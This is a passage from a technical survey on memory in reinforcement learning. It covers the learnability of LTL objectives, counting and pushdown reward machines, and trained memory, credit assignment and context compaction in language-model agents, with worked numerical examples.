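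For $\delta = 0.1$, this is about 1,600 samples when $p$ is one in a thousand and 1.6 million when $p$ is one in a million. Since $p$ can be arbitrarily small, no number of samples is enough for every environment. For any other formula that can't be decided in a fixed number of steps, Yang and colleagues find a pattern of labels that would make the formula true or false if it repeated forever, although at any point a different continuation could reverse the result. They use these patterns to label the states of two similar environments so that satisfying the formula is equivalent to reaching the goal.

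They also tested algorithms from three earlier papers in this environment, with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001. As the theorem predicts, the algorithms needed more samples to have a 90% chance of finding a near-optimal policy when $p$ was smaller.

One way to avoid the theorem is to assume more about the environment, as Křetínský and colleagues do with their lower bound on the transition probabilities. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, 459 attempts will reveal any given one with a probability of about 99%. Another way is to impose a deadline, and a third is to discount. With $\lambda = 0.99$ and $p$ at one in a million, the right action is worth about 0.0001 under $\mathsf{F}_\lambda$ and the wrong one is worth 0. An agent that can't tell the two actions apart is near-optimal whichever it picks, because neither is likely to reach the goal before discounting makes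 its value negligible.

Discounted LTL is therefore PAC-learnable even when its optimal policies need unbounded memory, while ordinary LTL has the opposite combination:

| Goal | Memory for an optimal policy in a finite process | PAC-learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted reward machine | Finite | Yes |
| LTL | Finite | Only if a fixed number of steps decides the formula |
| Discounted LTL, one discount factor | Finite | Yes |
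| Discounted LTL, several discount factors | Can be unbounded | Yes |

A utility that is always 0 or 1 is continuous exactly when its value is decided within a fixed number of steps. So the theorem about LTL is a special case in which continuity is both necessary and sufficient for learning. In their later work on general objectives, Yang and colleagues show that continuity isn't always necessary. They also drop the requirement that the number of samples be polynomial, so a goal can count as learnable even if the number is extremely large.

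Continuity guarantees that a suitable horizon exists, but an algorithm must also find it and calculate utilities from prefixes. *On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives* (Yang, 2025) therefore requires the utility to be computable, which means that a program can read a history step by step and, for any desired accuracy, output a close enough value after finitely many steps. Every computable utility is continuous, and Yang proves that an agent can learn near-optimal policies for any such utility with finite samples and finite computation.

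In one of Yang's examples, a robot must reach a flag without stepping in water before a random deadline, which has a 1/15 chance of arriving at each step. The chance that the deadline is more than $T$ steps away is $(14/15)^T$, so ignoring everything after $T$ steps changes the utility by at most that much. To keep the total error within 0.01, the algorithm can allow 0.005 for the cut-off, which requires $T = 77$, and 0.005 for what it fails to learn about those 77 steps. The same reasoning shows that reward machines are learnable, and so is geometric LTL, a variant of LTL whose temporal operators expire at random times.

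When no program can compute a utility in this sense, Yang proposes approximating it with a sequence of learnable utilities. For example, "eventually reach the goal" is the limit of $\mathsf{F}_\lambda$ as $\lambda$ approaches 1. The agent can learn a near-optimal policy for each $\lambda$, but it can't determine how close to 1 $\lambda$ needs to be. If the goal has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring at each step, $\lambda$ has to be about 0.999999 before the value of the right action reaches one half. At that discount factor, the horizon for an error of 0.01 is 4.6 million steps.

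## Counters and stacks: the measured cost of memory that grows

A reward machine with a counter can track any number of unfilled coffee requests, and its description stays short. The counter can still make learning harder, because the agent may have to learn what to do separately for each value.

### Counting reward automata

Bester and colleagues call a reward machine with one or more counters a counting reward automaton. Each counter holds a whole number that can't go below zero. At every step, the automaton reads the labels and checks which counters are at zero. It then emits a reward, moves to its next memory state and changes each counter by a fixed amount:

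$$(u', d) = \delta\big(u,\, L(s,a,s'),\, z(c)\big), \qquad c' = c + d.$$

Here $c$ is the list of counter values, $d$ is the list of changes, and $z(c)$ shows only which counters are zero. The automaton therefore can't directly test whether a counter equals 7. It can make silent moves, which read no labels.

In the letter task mentioned earlier, the agent must visit A until it turns into B, visit B once, and then visit C as many times as it visited A. If A turns into B after two visits, a successful run looks like this:

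| Label | Memory state afterwards | Counter afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Counting | 1 | 0 |
| A | Counting | 2 | 0 |
| B | Matching | 2 | 0 |
| C | Matching | 1 | 0 |
| C | Matching | 0 | 0 |
| None (silent move) | Finished | 0 | 1 |

The same three memory states work for two visits or two thousand.

The agent learns in a product process whose states combine the environment state, the memory state and the counter values. On a run of at most 100 steps, a counter that rises by at most 1 per step has 101 possible values, so two such counters have 10,201 combinations. Bester and colleagues extend the learning method of Toro Icarte and colleagues so that one real step updates the agent's estimates for every memory state and every combination of counter values. The method still converges to an optimal policy, but with two working memory states and two counters it makes 20,402 updates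 per step. Updating only for counter values that have already occurred can save time.

In 40 trials on a version of the letter task, this agent needed fewer steps to learn than agents with ordinary reward machines. Part of the gap comes from the set-up, in which a single counting automaton covered all numbers of As, while the other agents had a separate machine and had to learn a separate policy for each number.

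In a second task, the agent had to collect a random amount of mail, make one coffee for each person with mail, and deliver everything. Two counters and three working memory states cover any amount of mail. A reward machine needs a separate state for every combination of stage and counter values, so it grows with the largest amount of mail it must handle. Using counters means the designer does not have to write out a large machine, but the agent still has just as much to learn. A lookup table has as many rows either way, because the product process contains the same combinations.

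*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) compares counting automata with machines that can store numbers in variables. In its version of the task, the letter A displays a number from 1 to 10, and the agent must visit B, then C, then D that many times. The counting agent with the extra updates learned fastest for numbers up to 3. It failed above 3, but only because the researchers had not defined its labels for larger numbers.

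Donnelly and colleagues also argue that counting automata are poorly suited to comparing numbers. They calculate that an automaton that can test only for zero needs $M$ branches to send the agent to C after fewer than $M$ visits to A, and to D otherwise. That number looks too high if the automaton can subtract $M-1$ in one step and the counter stops at zero, because the counter is then above zero exactly when the agent has visited A at least $M$ times.

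### Pushdown reward machines

A stack is a list that can change only at one end, like a pile of plates. Varricchione and colleagues introduced pushdown reward machines, in which each step depends on the memory state, the labels and the top symbol of a single stack. The machine emits a reward, moves to its next memory state and replaces the top symbol with zero or more new ones. Symbols further down have no effect until they reach the top.

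Their main example is an agent that has to find a treasure in a maze and leave by the exact reverse of the path it took in. On the way in, the machine adds each move to the stack. On the way out, the agent must undo the move on top, which the machine then removes:

| Move | Stack afterwards (top on the right) |
|---|---|
| Up | up |
| Up | up, up |
| Right, to the treasure | up, up, right |
| Left | up, up |
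| Down | up |
| Down, to the exit | empty |

Any move on the way out that doesn't undo the top symbol fails the task.

A stack with only one kind of symbol is a counter, since only its height can vary. Varricchione and colleagues use this to translate any one-counter automaton into a pushdown machine. Adding 3 to the counter becomes adding three symbols to the stack, and subtracting 3 becomes three silent moves that remove one symbol each.

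With several kinds of symbol, the order matters as well, and the number of possible stacks grows much faster. For four directions and at most ten entries, it is

$$1 + 4 + 4^2 + \cdots + 4^{10} = \frac{4^{11}-1}{3} = 1{,}398{,}101.$$

A policy that sees only the top symbol must handle five cases, namely the four directions and an empty stack. In Varricchione and colleagues' terms, a top-$k$ policy sees at most the top $k$ symbols, and a full policy sees the whole stack.

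| What the policy sees | Cases, at most 10 entries | Cases, at most 20 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Top symbol | 5 | 5 |
| Top two symbols | 21 | 21 |
| Top three symbols | 85 | 85 |
| Full stack | 1,398,101 | about 1.5 trillion |

More generally, if a machine has $g \ge 2$ stack symbols and adds at most $p$ per step, a run of $n$ steps can produce on the order of $g^{np}$ different stacks. A top-$k$ policy has to distinguish only about $g^k$ cases, however long the run.

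In a maze of 100 cells, a table indexed by cell and top stack symbol needs 500 rows for each memory state. A table indexed by cell and full stack, with up to ten moves on the stack, would need about 140 million. Most of those pairs can't occur, because the path in determines the agent's cell, but up to 1.4 million remain for the way in alone.

This saving applies only to the policy's input. The machine still has to store every move on the stack until the agent undoes it. After 400 moves, the stack holds 400 symbols, or 800 bits, even though the agent sees only one of them.

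### Why two counters can replace any program

A single stack is more powerful than one counter and less powerful than two counters. For example, it can't check that an agent has walked the same route twice in the same order, because the first move of the route is at the bottom of the stack. Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that two counters can compute anything that a program with unlimited memory can, including this check.

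The proof encodes records as numbers. A computer's memory can be one long tape, which two stacks can replace, one for each side of the current position. A stack of zeros and ones can be read as a binary number whose last digit is the top symbol. Adding a 0 to the stack doubles the number, and adding a 1 doubles it and adds 1. Removing the top symbol halves the number, and the remainder is the symbol removed. To double a number held in one counter, the automaton subtracts 1 from that counter until it reaches 0, adding 2 to another counter each time.

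This construction takes up to four counters, which two can then simulate. One of the two holds all four numbers as powers of different primes, and the other serves as working space. If the four counters stand at 3, 1, 0 and 2, for instance, the single number is

$$2^3 \cdot 3^1 \cdot 5^0 \cdot 7^2 = 1{,}176.$$

The result puts no limit on how large the numbers become or how long the automaton takes to change them. For the reversal task, both are exponential. As before, the automaton needs a separate configuration for each of the $2^m$ strings of $m$ binary symbols. An automaton with $q$ memory states and $k$ counters that never exceed $t$ has at most $q(t+1)^k$ configurations, so

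$$q\,(t+1)^k \ge 2^m.$$

With 40 symbols and ten memory states, a single counter must be able to reach about 110 billion. With two counters, each must be able to reach about 330,000, and with four, about 575. Adding counters lowers the number each must reach, but together they must still allow at least 110 billion combinations of values.

Fischer, Meyer and Rosenberg gave this argument in *Counter Machines and Counter Languages* (1968). They concluded that the automaton needs exponentially many moves to reach such large values, because a counter changes by only a fixed amount per move. They also proved that a machine that can reread its input needs only on the order of $n^2/\log n$ moves for an input of length $n$. An automaton that scores an agent can't reread its input, because it reads each event once, when it happens.

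### When the top of the stack is enough

On the way into the maze, the agent needs only its position, and on the way out, the top symbol determines its next move. Varricchione and colleagues give a general test for whether a top-$k$ policy can do as well as one that sees the whole stack. The designer first solves the process with the full stack by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values converge, then groups situations that have the same environment state, memory state and top $k$ symbols. If all situations within each group have the same value and the same best actions, the symbols further down don't affect the best achievable return.

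A stack without a size limit gives infinitely many situations to check. Capping the stack at, say, the length of an episode makes the number finite, and the result then applies to the capped problem. Running the test still means solving the large problem that a top-$k$ policy was supposed to avoid, so the test is most useful on small versions of a task.

The test is also stricter than necessary. Suppose the agent can reach the treasure in three moves or nine, and both paths end with the same move. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of 1 at the exit, the way out is worth 0.81 after the short path and 0.43 after the long one. The test fails because these values differ, even though the best move is the same after both paths. A top-$k$ policy loses nothing as long as each group shares a best action.

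In an experiment with paint stains, the lower symbols do matter. The stack starts with one symbol for each of one to five stains, and the agent can request one to five units of soap at a time. A request for $i$ units costs $i/(i+1)$, so requesting five units at once costs 0.83, while requesting them one at a time costs 2.5. Varricchione and colleagues trained five agents, which could see between one and five symbols. Agents that could see more symbols did better, and only the agent that could see all five was optimal.

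The loss in this task can be small. If surplus soap is simply wasted, an agent that sees only the top symbol can request five units every time, at a cost of 0.83. An agent that sees the whole stack has an average cost of 0.71 when each number of stains is equally likely.

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Recursive Reinforcement Learning*, instead keep the relevant information from the whole stack. Their environments consist of parts that call one another like procedures in a program, and the stack lists the unfinished calls. Each part has one or more exits. While the agent is inside a part, the stack affects only the reward the agent can expect after leaving by each exit, so the policy can use these expected values in place of the stack.

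If two stacks give expected values that differ by the same constant at every exit, the best policy is the same for both. This is the merging test with $b = 1$. A part with a single exit has only one value, so any two stacks pass the test and the agent can ignore the stack. With three exits, the policy needs three numbers, no matter how many calls are unfinished.

These numbers are harder to use than a top symbol, because the agent has to learn them while its policy is still changing. Hahn and colleagues prove that their learning method converges when every part has one exit or when the environment is deterministic, but not in general. They also prove that, in the general case, no algorithm can always decide whether some policy earns more than a given amount. With discounting, an agent can still learn the best achievable value to any desired accuracy.

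In one experiment, an agent on a three-by-three grid had to reach the centre by a sequence of moves that reads the same backwards. It could lengthen the sequence by pushing against a wall. A neural network that received the expected values found an optimal policy, but a standard network that treated calls and returns as ordinary steps did not find a good one.

### Results in five domains

Varricchione and colleagues also compared agents on five simulated tasks. "Extra updates" in the table refers to the learning method of Bester and colleagues.

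| Task | Agents | Reliable by the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | Top symbol; full stack; counters with and without extra updates | Top symbol; counters with extra updates |
| One treasure, 5 × 5 maze | The same four | All except counters with extra updates |
| One treasure, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 mazes | The same four | Top symbol |
| Several treasures, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 mazes | Top symbol; full stack | Top symbol |
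| Eight deliveries, 20 × 20 grid | Top symbol, top two and full stack, each with ordinary and hierarchical learning | Top symbol with either method; top two with hierarchical learning |
| Touching balls in order, two map sizes | Top symbol; plain network; recurrent network | Top symbol |

The agents that saw the full stack had all the information they needed to solve the tasks, so they failed because they learned too slowly. In the letter task, the full-stack agent and the counting agent without extra updates began to improve only towards the end of training, and Varricchione and colleagues expect that both would have caught up if trained for longer.

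The counting agents also failed in the larger mazes because their automaton took too long to count. It stored the path as a number in base 4, which can exceed a trillion after 20 moves, and it could change that number only by fixed amounts. Episodes had a real-time limit, and the researchers think most ended early while the automaton was still counting. The extra updates added to the problem because they had to cover exponentially many counter values. The maze results therefore reflect how long the automaton took to run as well as how quickly the agents learned. A different encoding could have been faster, but Fischer and colleagues' argument implies that no encoding avoids the exponential growth.

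In the delivery task, an event at the start sets the types of place the agent must visit, such as a clothing store and then a shopping mall. The hierarchical agents learned a separate skill for each part of the task, and the one that saw the top two symbols learned fastest. The researchers suggest that it could plan its first stop with the second in mind, which helps when there are several places of the same type.

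The researchers then trained agents on four deliveries per episode and tested them on eight. The two hierarchical agents, which saw one or two symbols, eventually completed all eight reliably. The two that used ordinary Q-learning improved but didn't get that far. An agent that sees only the next one or two stops can't tell a list of eight from a list of four at any moment. The test didn't include a full-stack agent, whose table would have had no learned values for lists longer than four.

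In the last task, set in a continuous space, the agent had to touch eight balls numbered 2 to 9, in any order, while the machine recorded whether each number was odd or even. The agent then had to go through this record in reverse, touching ball 0 for each even number and ball 1 for each odd one. On the smaller map, the agent that saw the top symbol of the stack succeeded almost immediately. An agent with a recurrent network, which can learn to carry information from step to step, improved a good deal but remained erratic. On the larger map, only the agent with the stack learned the task, and it succeeded consistently from the 20th episode.

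That comparison is between memory a designer supplied and memory an agent had to develop. The pushdown machine recorded exactly the right facts and presented them in the order the agent needed. The recurrent network had to learn from rewards alone that odd and even mattered, and how to store the sequence.

### From small grids to larger systems

None of these tasks needed unbounded memory, because every episode had a limited length. In the ball task, four of the numbers are even and four are odd, so the finished record can take only 70 forms, and an ordinary reward machine could track it. The experiments measure how the size of the policy's input affects learning when training is limited.

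These studies measure the cost of growing memory mostly for lookup tables. A neural network could take the stack or the counter values as numbers and apply what it learns about one value to others. Varricchione and colleagues did not test a network that reads the whole stack, so their results don't show how much a larger system would gain from seeing only the top. Donnelly and colleagues recommend giving a network the numbers directly, but note that learning is not guaranteed to converge when there are infinitely many memory states.

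Larger systems would also need someone or something to write the machine and its labels. Krug and Neider point out that a labelling function has to be general enough for many tasks and specific enough for each one, so the designer must either keep extending it or anticipate every task in advance. The language and vision models that Parac and Ardon use can do much of this work, but the machines they produce have a finite set of states and no counter or stack. Varricchione and colleagues leave constructing pushdown machines automatically to future research. Bester and colleagues had ChatGPT write an automaton from a description in ordinary English, but the task was to collect exactly one item of mail and deliver it without breaking a decoration, which requires no counter.

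## Learned memory in neural networks and language-model agents

A counter or a stack works when a designer knows what the agent should record. For an agent that repairs software or answers questions about thousands of pages of text, nobody can list in advance which earlier events will matter, so nobody can define the classes of prefix or the labels that separate them. Such an agent needs a general-purpose memory and has to learn how to use it through training.

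### Windows, recurrent states, attention and summaries

The simplest general-purpose memory is a window that holds the last $k$ steps. It loses everything older, so it fails whenever the gap between an event and its use can exceed $k$. The coffee robot needs one bit to remember an open request, but a 100-step window loses the request if the delivery takes more than 100 steps.

A recurrent neural network keeps a fixed-length list of numbers, called its state, and computes a new state from the old one and the latest observation. It can store one bit for any number of steps, but training has to find an update rule that preserves the bit. The network may overwrite information if keeping it did not improve performance during training.

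A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, keeps information about every token (a word or part of a word) it has read. Its attention mechanism scores the relevance of each earlier token and averages the stored information, weighted by those scores. The stored information grows with every token, and attention may fail to pick out the relevant part.

A language model can also write a summary of what has happened and continue from that. It then loses whatever the summary leaves out, unless the agent can still look up the original text.

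### Training the memory for reward

Many earlier methods trained an agent's memory to predict the next observation. Accurate prediction can require a great deal of detail that has no effect on reward. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* instead trains the memory and the policy together to earn reward. The agent has a finite set of memory states and two neural networks. One network chooses the next memory state $m_t$ from the old memory state, the last action and the new observation $o_t$. The other chooses an action from the memory state alone. Writing to memory is thus one more action, and the algorithm reinforces it in the same way. After a run of $H$ steps, it adjusts the networks' parameters $\theta$ in the direction

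$$\hat g = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big(\sum_{\ell=t}^{H} r_\ell\Big)\,\nabla_\theta\big[\log \nu_\theta(m_t \mid m_{t-1},a_{t-1},o_t) + \log \phi_\theta(a_t \mid m_t)\big],$$

where $\nu_\theta$ and $\phi_\theta$ are the probabilities that the two networks give to the choices they made. Each choice becomes more likely in proportion to the reward that came after it. On average, $\hat g$ is the gradient of the expected return.

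The researchers compared this method with two that learn by prediction, using memories of similar size, on five tasks with 10 random seeds and a million steps each. In one task, the agent saw only whether a machine looked healthy or degraded, while hidden wear built up with use. In another, it had to balance a pole knowing the velocities but not the positions. The method that trained for reward did better in all five tasks, although its results fluctuated more during training. The agent needed memory in these tasks mainly to infer hidden facts about the environment, so these results are weaker evidence about goals that depend on the past.

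The accompanying theorem guarantees only that the gradient approaches zero, and the task with the coin and the fruit shows how little that can mean. Suppose the memory has two states. The agent enters state 1 with probability $a$ after an apple and $b$ after a pear. It then picks an apple with probability $x$ in state 1 and $y$ in state 0. Its chance of ending with one of each is

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(b-a)(x-y).$$

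If $a=b$ and $x=y$, changing any one of the four numbers leaves the chance at one half, so the gradient is zero. Recording the fruit doesn't help while the agent's picks don't depend on the memory, and consulting the memory doesn't help while it contains nothing about the fruit. Random starting values will normally avoid this point, but learning is slow near it.

### What a reward teaches a memory to keep

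*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) compared five recurrent networks and one network without memory on three tasks, with 10 seeds for each combination. In the first task, the agent had to cross a grid along an invisible path. Stepping off the path sent the agent back to the start, so it had to remember the part it had already found.

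| Reward in the path task | Success of RetNet, one of the recurrent networks |
|---|---|
| 1 for reaching the goal | 16% |
| Also 0.1 for each step of progress along the path | 75% |
| Also a tiny reward, about as frequent, for re-entering known squares | 7% |

Frequent rewards helped only when the agent had to remember the path to earn them. The reward that didn't help was also 128 times smaller than the one that did, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what was rewarded. Still, the network did worse with the smaller reward than with no extra reward.

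A penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path reduced the success rate of all six networks to zero, although it was too small to change the best policy. The agents learned to stay on known safe squares. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar squares brought RetNet's success rate back up to 55%.

Without the penalty, the same bonus raised RetNet from 16% to 56%, but raised the GRU, an older type of recurrent network, only from 14% to 18%. The network without memory, which couldn't remember the path that exploring revealed, fell from 6% to zero.

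The second task required much less memory. The agent had to look at an object near the start and use what it had seen much later to choose between two corridors. Three of the recurrent networks did no better than chance without the bonus and succeeded more than 90% of the time with it. Once the agent had a reason to look at the object, any of these networks could remember the one bit it needed.

The third task was a reversal task with ten symbols. The GRU succeeded in 90% of attempts and the similar LSTM in 91%. Mamba-2, a newer design, succeeded in 1%, and RetNet, which had benefited greatly from the bonus in the path task, never succeeded. Rewarding each correct symbol instead of the whole sequence barely changed these results. Malegaonkar and colleagues used the same training settings for every network, so tuning each one separately might narrow the gap.

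They also describe the rewards with reward machines. A machine with a single memory state can score the path task, because it only has to check whether the agent has reached the goal. The agent needs far more memory because the path is hidden, whereas the lorry driver could see everything relevant and needed less memory than the scoring machine. A reward that scores the task correctly therefore may not teach the agent what to remember. In the reversal task, by contrast, any machine that gives the correct rewards has to store the whole sequence.

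### One score for a finished transcript

Language-model agents often get a single reward for a long run. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes the usual setup. At each turn, the model writes out its reasoning, takes an action such as calling a search tool, and receives an observation. On the last turn it gives an answer, and the run scores 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. This score is a history utility that depends only on the question and the final answer. When people instead choose between two complete responses, the utility can depend on every word.

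A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), applies this score to every token. The model attempts the same question several times. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and makes all the tokens in that attempt more or less likely in proportion to the difference. If two of eight attempts succeed, every token in those two gets 0.75 and every token in the other six gets −0.25. (Some versions also divide by the standard deviation.) A pointless search in a successful attempt therefore gets as much credit as the search that found the answer.

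### Whether scoring each step makes learning easier

The alternative is to score every step, for example by having experts mark each line of a solution, but this takes much more human effort. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) asked whether learning from final scores is inherently harder or whether current algorithms use them badly.

They start with $n$ recorded runs of $H$ steps, each labelled only with its total reward $R_i$. They assume that the total is a sum of unknown Markov rewards and estimate these by least squares, choosing the reward function $\hat r$ that minimises

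$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H}\hat r(s_h^i,a_h^i) - R_i\Big)^2.$$

Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then use the estimates. For any policy, the resulting error in expected return is at most proportional to $H^{3/2}\sqrt{C/n}$, apart from a factor that depends on the number of reward functions considered and the confidence required. The number $C$ measures how well the data cover the policy. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the policy takes that action in that state to how often the recorded runs do.

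The result matters because of $C$. Suppose there are 20 steps with one state and two actions each, and the recorded agent chose at random. A policy that always takes a particular action at each step takes it twice as often as the recorded agent did, so $C=2$. But the policy produces its exact sequence of 20 actions about a million times as often. A straightforward analysis of whole-run scores would depend on that factor of a million, but Jia and colleagues proved that the factor of 2 is enough.

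Errors in the estimated rewards can cancel. The estimates might be too high early in a run and too low later, yet give the right total. But if many runs pass through the same state, the data combine different beginnings with different endings, and the errors can't cancel in every combination. So if the totals are correct, the partial sums must also be nearly correct, up to a constant for each state. This argument applies only to utilities that add up across steps, unlike the one in the fruit task.

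The argument also requires different runs to reach the same state. When a language model writes one token at a time, the state is the entire text so far, so texts that begin differently never reach the same state. The coverage number $C$ then becomes as large as the ratio for whole histories. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss a method that trains language models on preferences between pairs of responses. Their bound is more useful in settings such as robotics, where many histories lead to the same physical state.

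Learning still requires more runs when only each run's total reward is scored. Ren and Xie (2026) proved in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that, for runs of $H$ steps with each step's reward between 0 and 1, the number of runs needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows as $H^4/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithms. They compare this with a known lower bound of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ for data with step rewards. No algorithm can avoid the extra factor of $H$, even if the environment is deterministic and has only one state per step.

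If the utility isn't a sum of per-step rewards, the number of runs needed for learning can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose a run succeeds only if every step is correct, as in a proof that one wrong line invalidates. With 20 steps, two actions per step and one correct action each time, an agent choosing at random succeeds about once in a million runs, and a failure reveals almost nothing about which step went wrong. Ren and Xie prove a bound that implies a learner needs at least 262,144 recorded runs to guarantee an expected shortfall below one eighth. With a score for each step, a handful of runs would usually reveal all 20 correct actions.

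But an agent needs no memory to pursue this goal, because the best action at each step is the same whatever happened before. The amount of memory a utility requires therefore does not indicate how hard that utility is to learn from a single score.

An agent that collects its own data faces similar limits. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that learns efficiently from total scores when some fixed set of data could cover all the policies under consideration. They also construct two-step problems in which the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number $d$ of features that determine the reward, although about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ runs are enough with step rewards. Finally, they show that if an agent estimates the rewards first and explores afterwards, a wrong estimate can keep it in a region where it never collects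 the data that would correct the estimate.

### Turning one score into many

Designers can also generate step scores automatically from a reference policy's expected success, as Setlur and colleagues did with their prover. Any reference policy works if the reward is the change in expected success, as with the telescoping rewards. Jia and colleagues prove that using the expected success itself as the reward can fail.

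Suppose an agent first chooses a method and then carries it out. Method A is worth 1 if the agent carries it out properly and 0 otherwise. Method B is worth 0.6 either way. The reference policy always carries out A badly, so expected success is 0 after the agent chooses A and 1 after the agent carries it out properly. For B, it is 0.6 at both steps. Adding up these values gives 1 for A and 1.2 for B, so an agent that maximizes the sum picks B, the worse method. Adding up the changes in expected success instead gives 1 for A and 0.6 for B, each minus the same starting forecast, so A correctly ranks higher.

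*Agentic In-Context Learning* states that, in general, step rewards are safe if and only if every way of maximising their total also maximises the final outcome. A misleading reward at a single step does no harm if later rewards make up for it.

In 2026, several groups tried to divide credit among a run's turns without extra runs or a separate network trained to forecast success. *AgentOPSD* (2026) keeps a running estimate of the probability that the run will succeed and credits each turn by how much it changes that estimate. The estimate is in log-odds, so going from 50% to 73% counts as much as going from 73% to 88%. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, agents trained this way did better than agents trained with GRPO at both model sizes tested. Removing either the grouping of tokens into turns or the dependence on earlier turns worsened the results.

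*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes the score for the whole run with a comparison for each step. The mixture at each step depends on the probability the model assigned to its own response. The method had the highest average success of those compared on both ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The models had 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the size of the benefit for the strongest models is uncertain.

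A model may also learn to judge steps without scores for individual steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses models that reason in writing before deciding whether a solution is correct. If the final verdict is usually right, and the correctness of the solution's steps largely determines the outcome, the reasoning must contain information about those steps. The argument weakens if the model can tell the answer before it starts reasoning, if its verdicts remain inaccurate after training, or if the outcome depends only loosely on the steps.

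### The price of keeping the full record

Better credit assignment can teach an agent which earlier events matter, but a transformer still has to store them. For every token, each layer of the network stores two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, for each of its key-value heads. Take a model with 80 layers and 8 such heads, where each list has 128 numbers of 2 bytes. The storage per token is

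$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes}.$$

A million tokens therefore take about 328 gigabytes in the form that attention can use immediately. The text itself takes only about 2 megabytes on disk, because 17 bits are enough to identify each token in a vocabulary of 128,000.

Computation grows even faster. Ordinary attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of the record roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Users also pay for long records. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a standard price of \$10 per million input tokens. At that price, submitting a full million-token record costs \$10 each time, though different rates apply to text the system has cached.

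Storing everything doesn't guarantee that the model can use it. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for developers, uses the term "context rot" for the way models get worse at using their context as it fills up. This problem is much smaller in the newest models. On a test of retrieving particular passages from records of 512,000 to a million tokens, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, compared with 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Retrieving a passage is easier than noticing, hundreds of steps later, that it matters, so these scores are an upper limit on how well such an agent uses its past.

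### Summaries and notes

Most agents for long tasks limit how much of the record they keep in view. One common method is compaction, which Anthropic's *Compaction* describes as replacing stale content with short summaries. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing AI models, offers several variants. According to UK AISI's *Compaction*, it can use a model provider's own method, have a model summarise the messages, delete tool-call results and earlier reasoning, or keep a fixed percentage of the record.

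Deleting part of an agent's record can improve its results. tianpan.co's *Context Engineering* (2026) reports an experiment by the software company JetBrains in which an agent kept only its most recent tool results. With Qwen3-Coder 480B, the agent solved 2.6% more tasks than with the full record, at 52% lower cost. This account is second-hand and covers one model on programming tasks, where old file listings and test output quickly become useless. An agent that needed an early tool result at the end of its task would do worse.

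Repeated summarising has a different risk, because each summary is made from the previous one. OpenAI warns that this compaction can lose details such as why an attempted fix failed. In OpenAI's programming tool Codex, GPT-6 Astra can instead write notes that last from one context window to the next, and it can search earlier windows for anything the notes omit. The agent then needs only enough in its notes to realise that there is something to look up. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental feature and planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks.

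Anthropic similarly separated what stays in an agent's context from what goes into storage. Its announcement *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* introduced a way to clear parts of the context and a memory tool, which lets an agent create, read and edit files that survive the clearing. In these systems the full record can stay in storage, and only the parts the agent retrieves take up space in its context.

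### A fixed-size memory trained by the final score

A model can also learn from experience what to write down. In *MEM1* (2025), an agent that answers questions by searching the web rewrites a cumulative summary at every turn, and this summary is its only lasting memory. *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to very long documents and measured the losses.

Their model reads a document in chunks of 5,000 tokens. At each step its input is the question, the next chunk and a memory of at most 1,024 tokens, and it writes a new memory that replaces the old one. After the last chunk, it answers from the question and the memory alone. Each step fits in a context window of about 8,000 tokens, however long the document is. The only reward is for a correct final answer, and the training method gives every earlier memory update the same credit as the answer.

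Yu and colleagues trained the model on documents of about 60,000 tokens and tested it on much longer ones. They compared it with models that read the whole document at once, including one built for contexts of up to a million tokens:

| Document length in tokens | Trained memory, 14 billion parameters | Full document, 14 billion parameters, built for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 80% | 60% |
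| 112,000 | 81% | 50% |
| 224,000 | 77% | 38% |
| 448,000 | 80% | 9% |
| 896,000 | 76% | 0% |
| 3,500,000 | 71% | Not tested |

A 3.5-million-token document requires about 700 memory updates, so losing only nine percentage points means the memory was very reliable. If each update had kept a needed fact with 99% probability, a fact from the first chunk would have survived to the end less than one time in a thousand. The method also needs about 260 times fewer token comparisons than ordinary attention over the whole document. The models it was compared with date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-6 Astra's retrieval scores suggest that reading everything at once would now work far better at lengths up to a million tokens.

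The advantage was much smaller on shorter documents with more relevant information per page. On a group of question-answering tests with such documents, the 14-billion-parameter model with trained memory averaged 51.0, and a 32-billion-parameter model that read the full text averaged 50.7.

The long-document test also favours a small memory because the model knows the question before it starts reading. Only a few facts affect the answer, so the model can discard nearly everything, and documents that agree on those facts can share a memory state. At about 17 bits per token, 1,024 tokens can hold at most about 17,400 bits, which is ample for a few names and dates. If the question came after the document and could be about any detail in it, the model would need to retain almost the whole text, and training could not make 3.5 million tokens fit into 1,024.

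## What happens when the record of the past is missing or wrong

When an agent consults its record before every action, a gap or an error in that record affects everything the agent does afterwards. This can do much more damage than a fact missing from a reader's notes, which may lead to one wrong answer.

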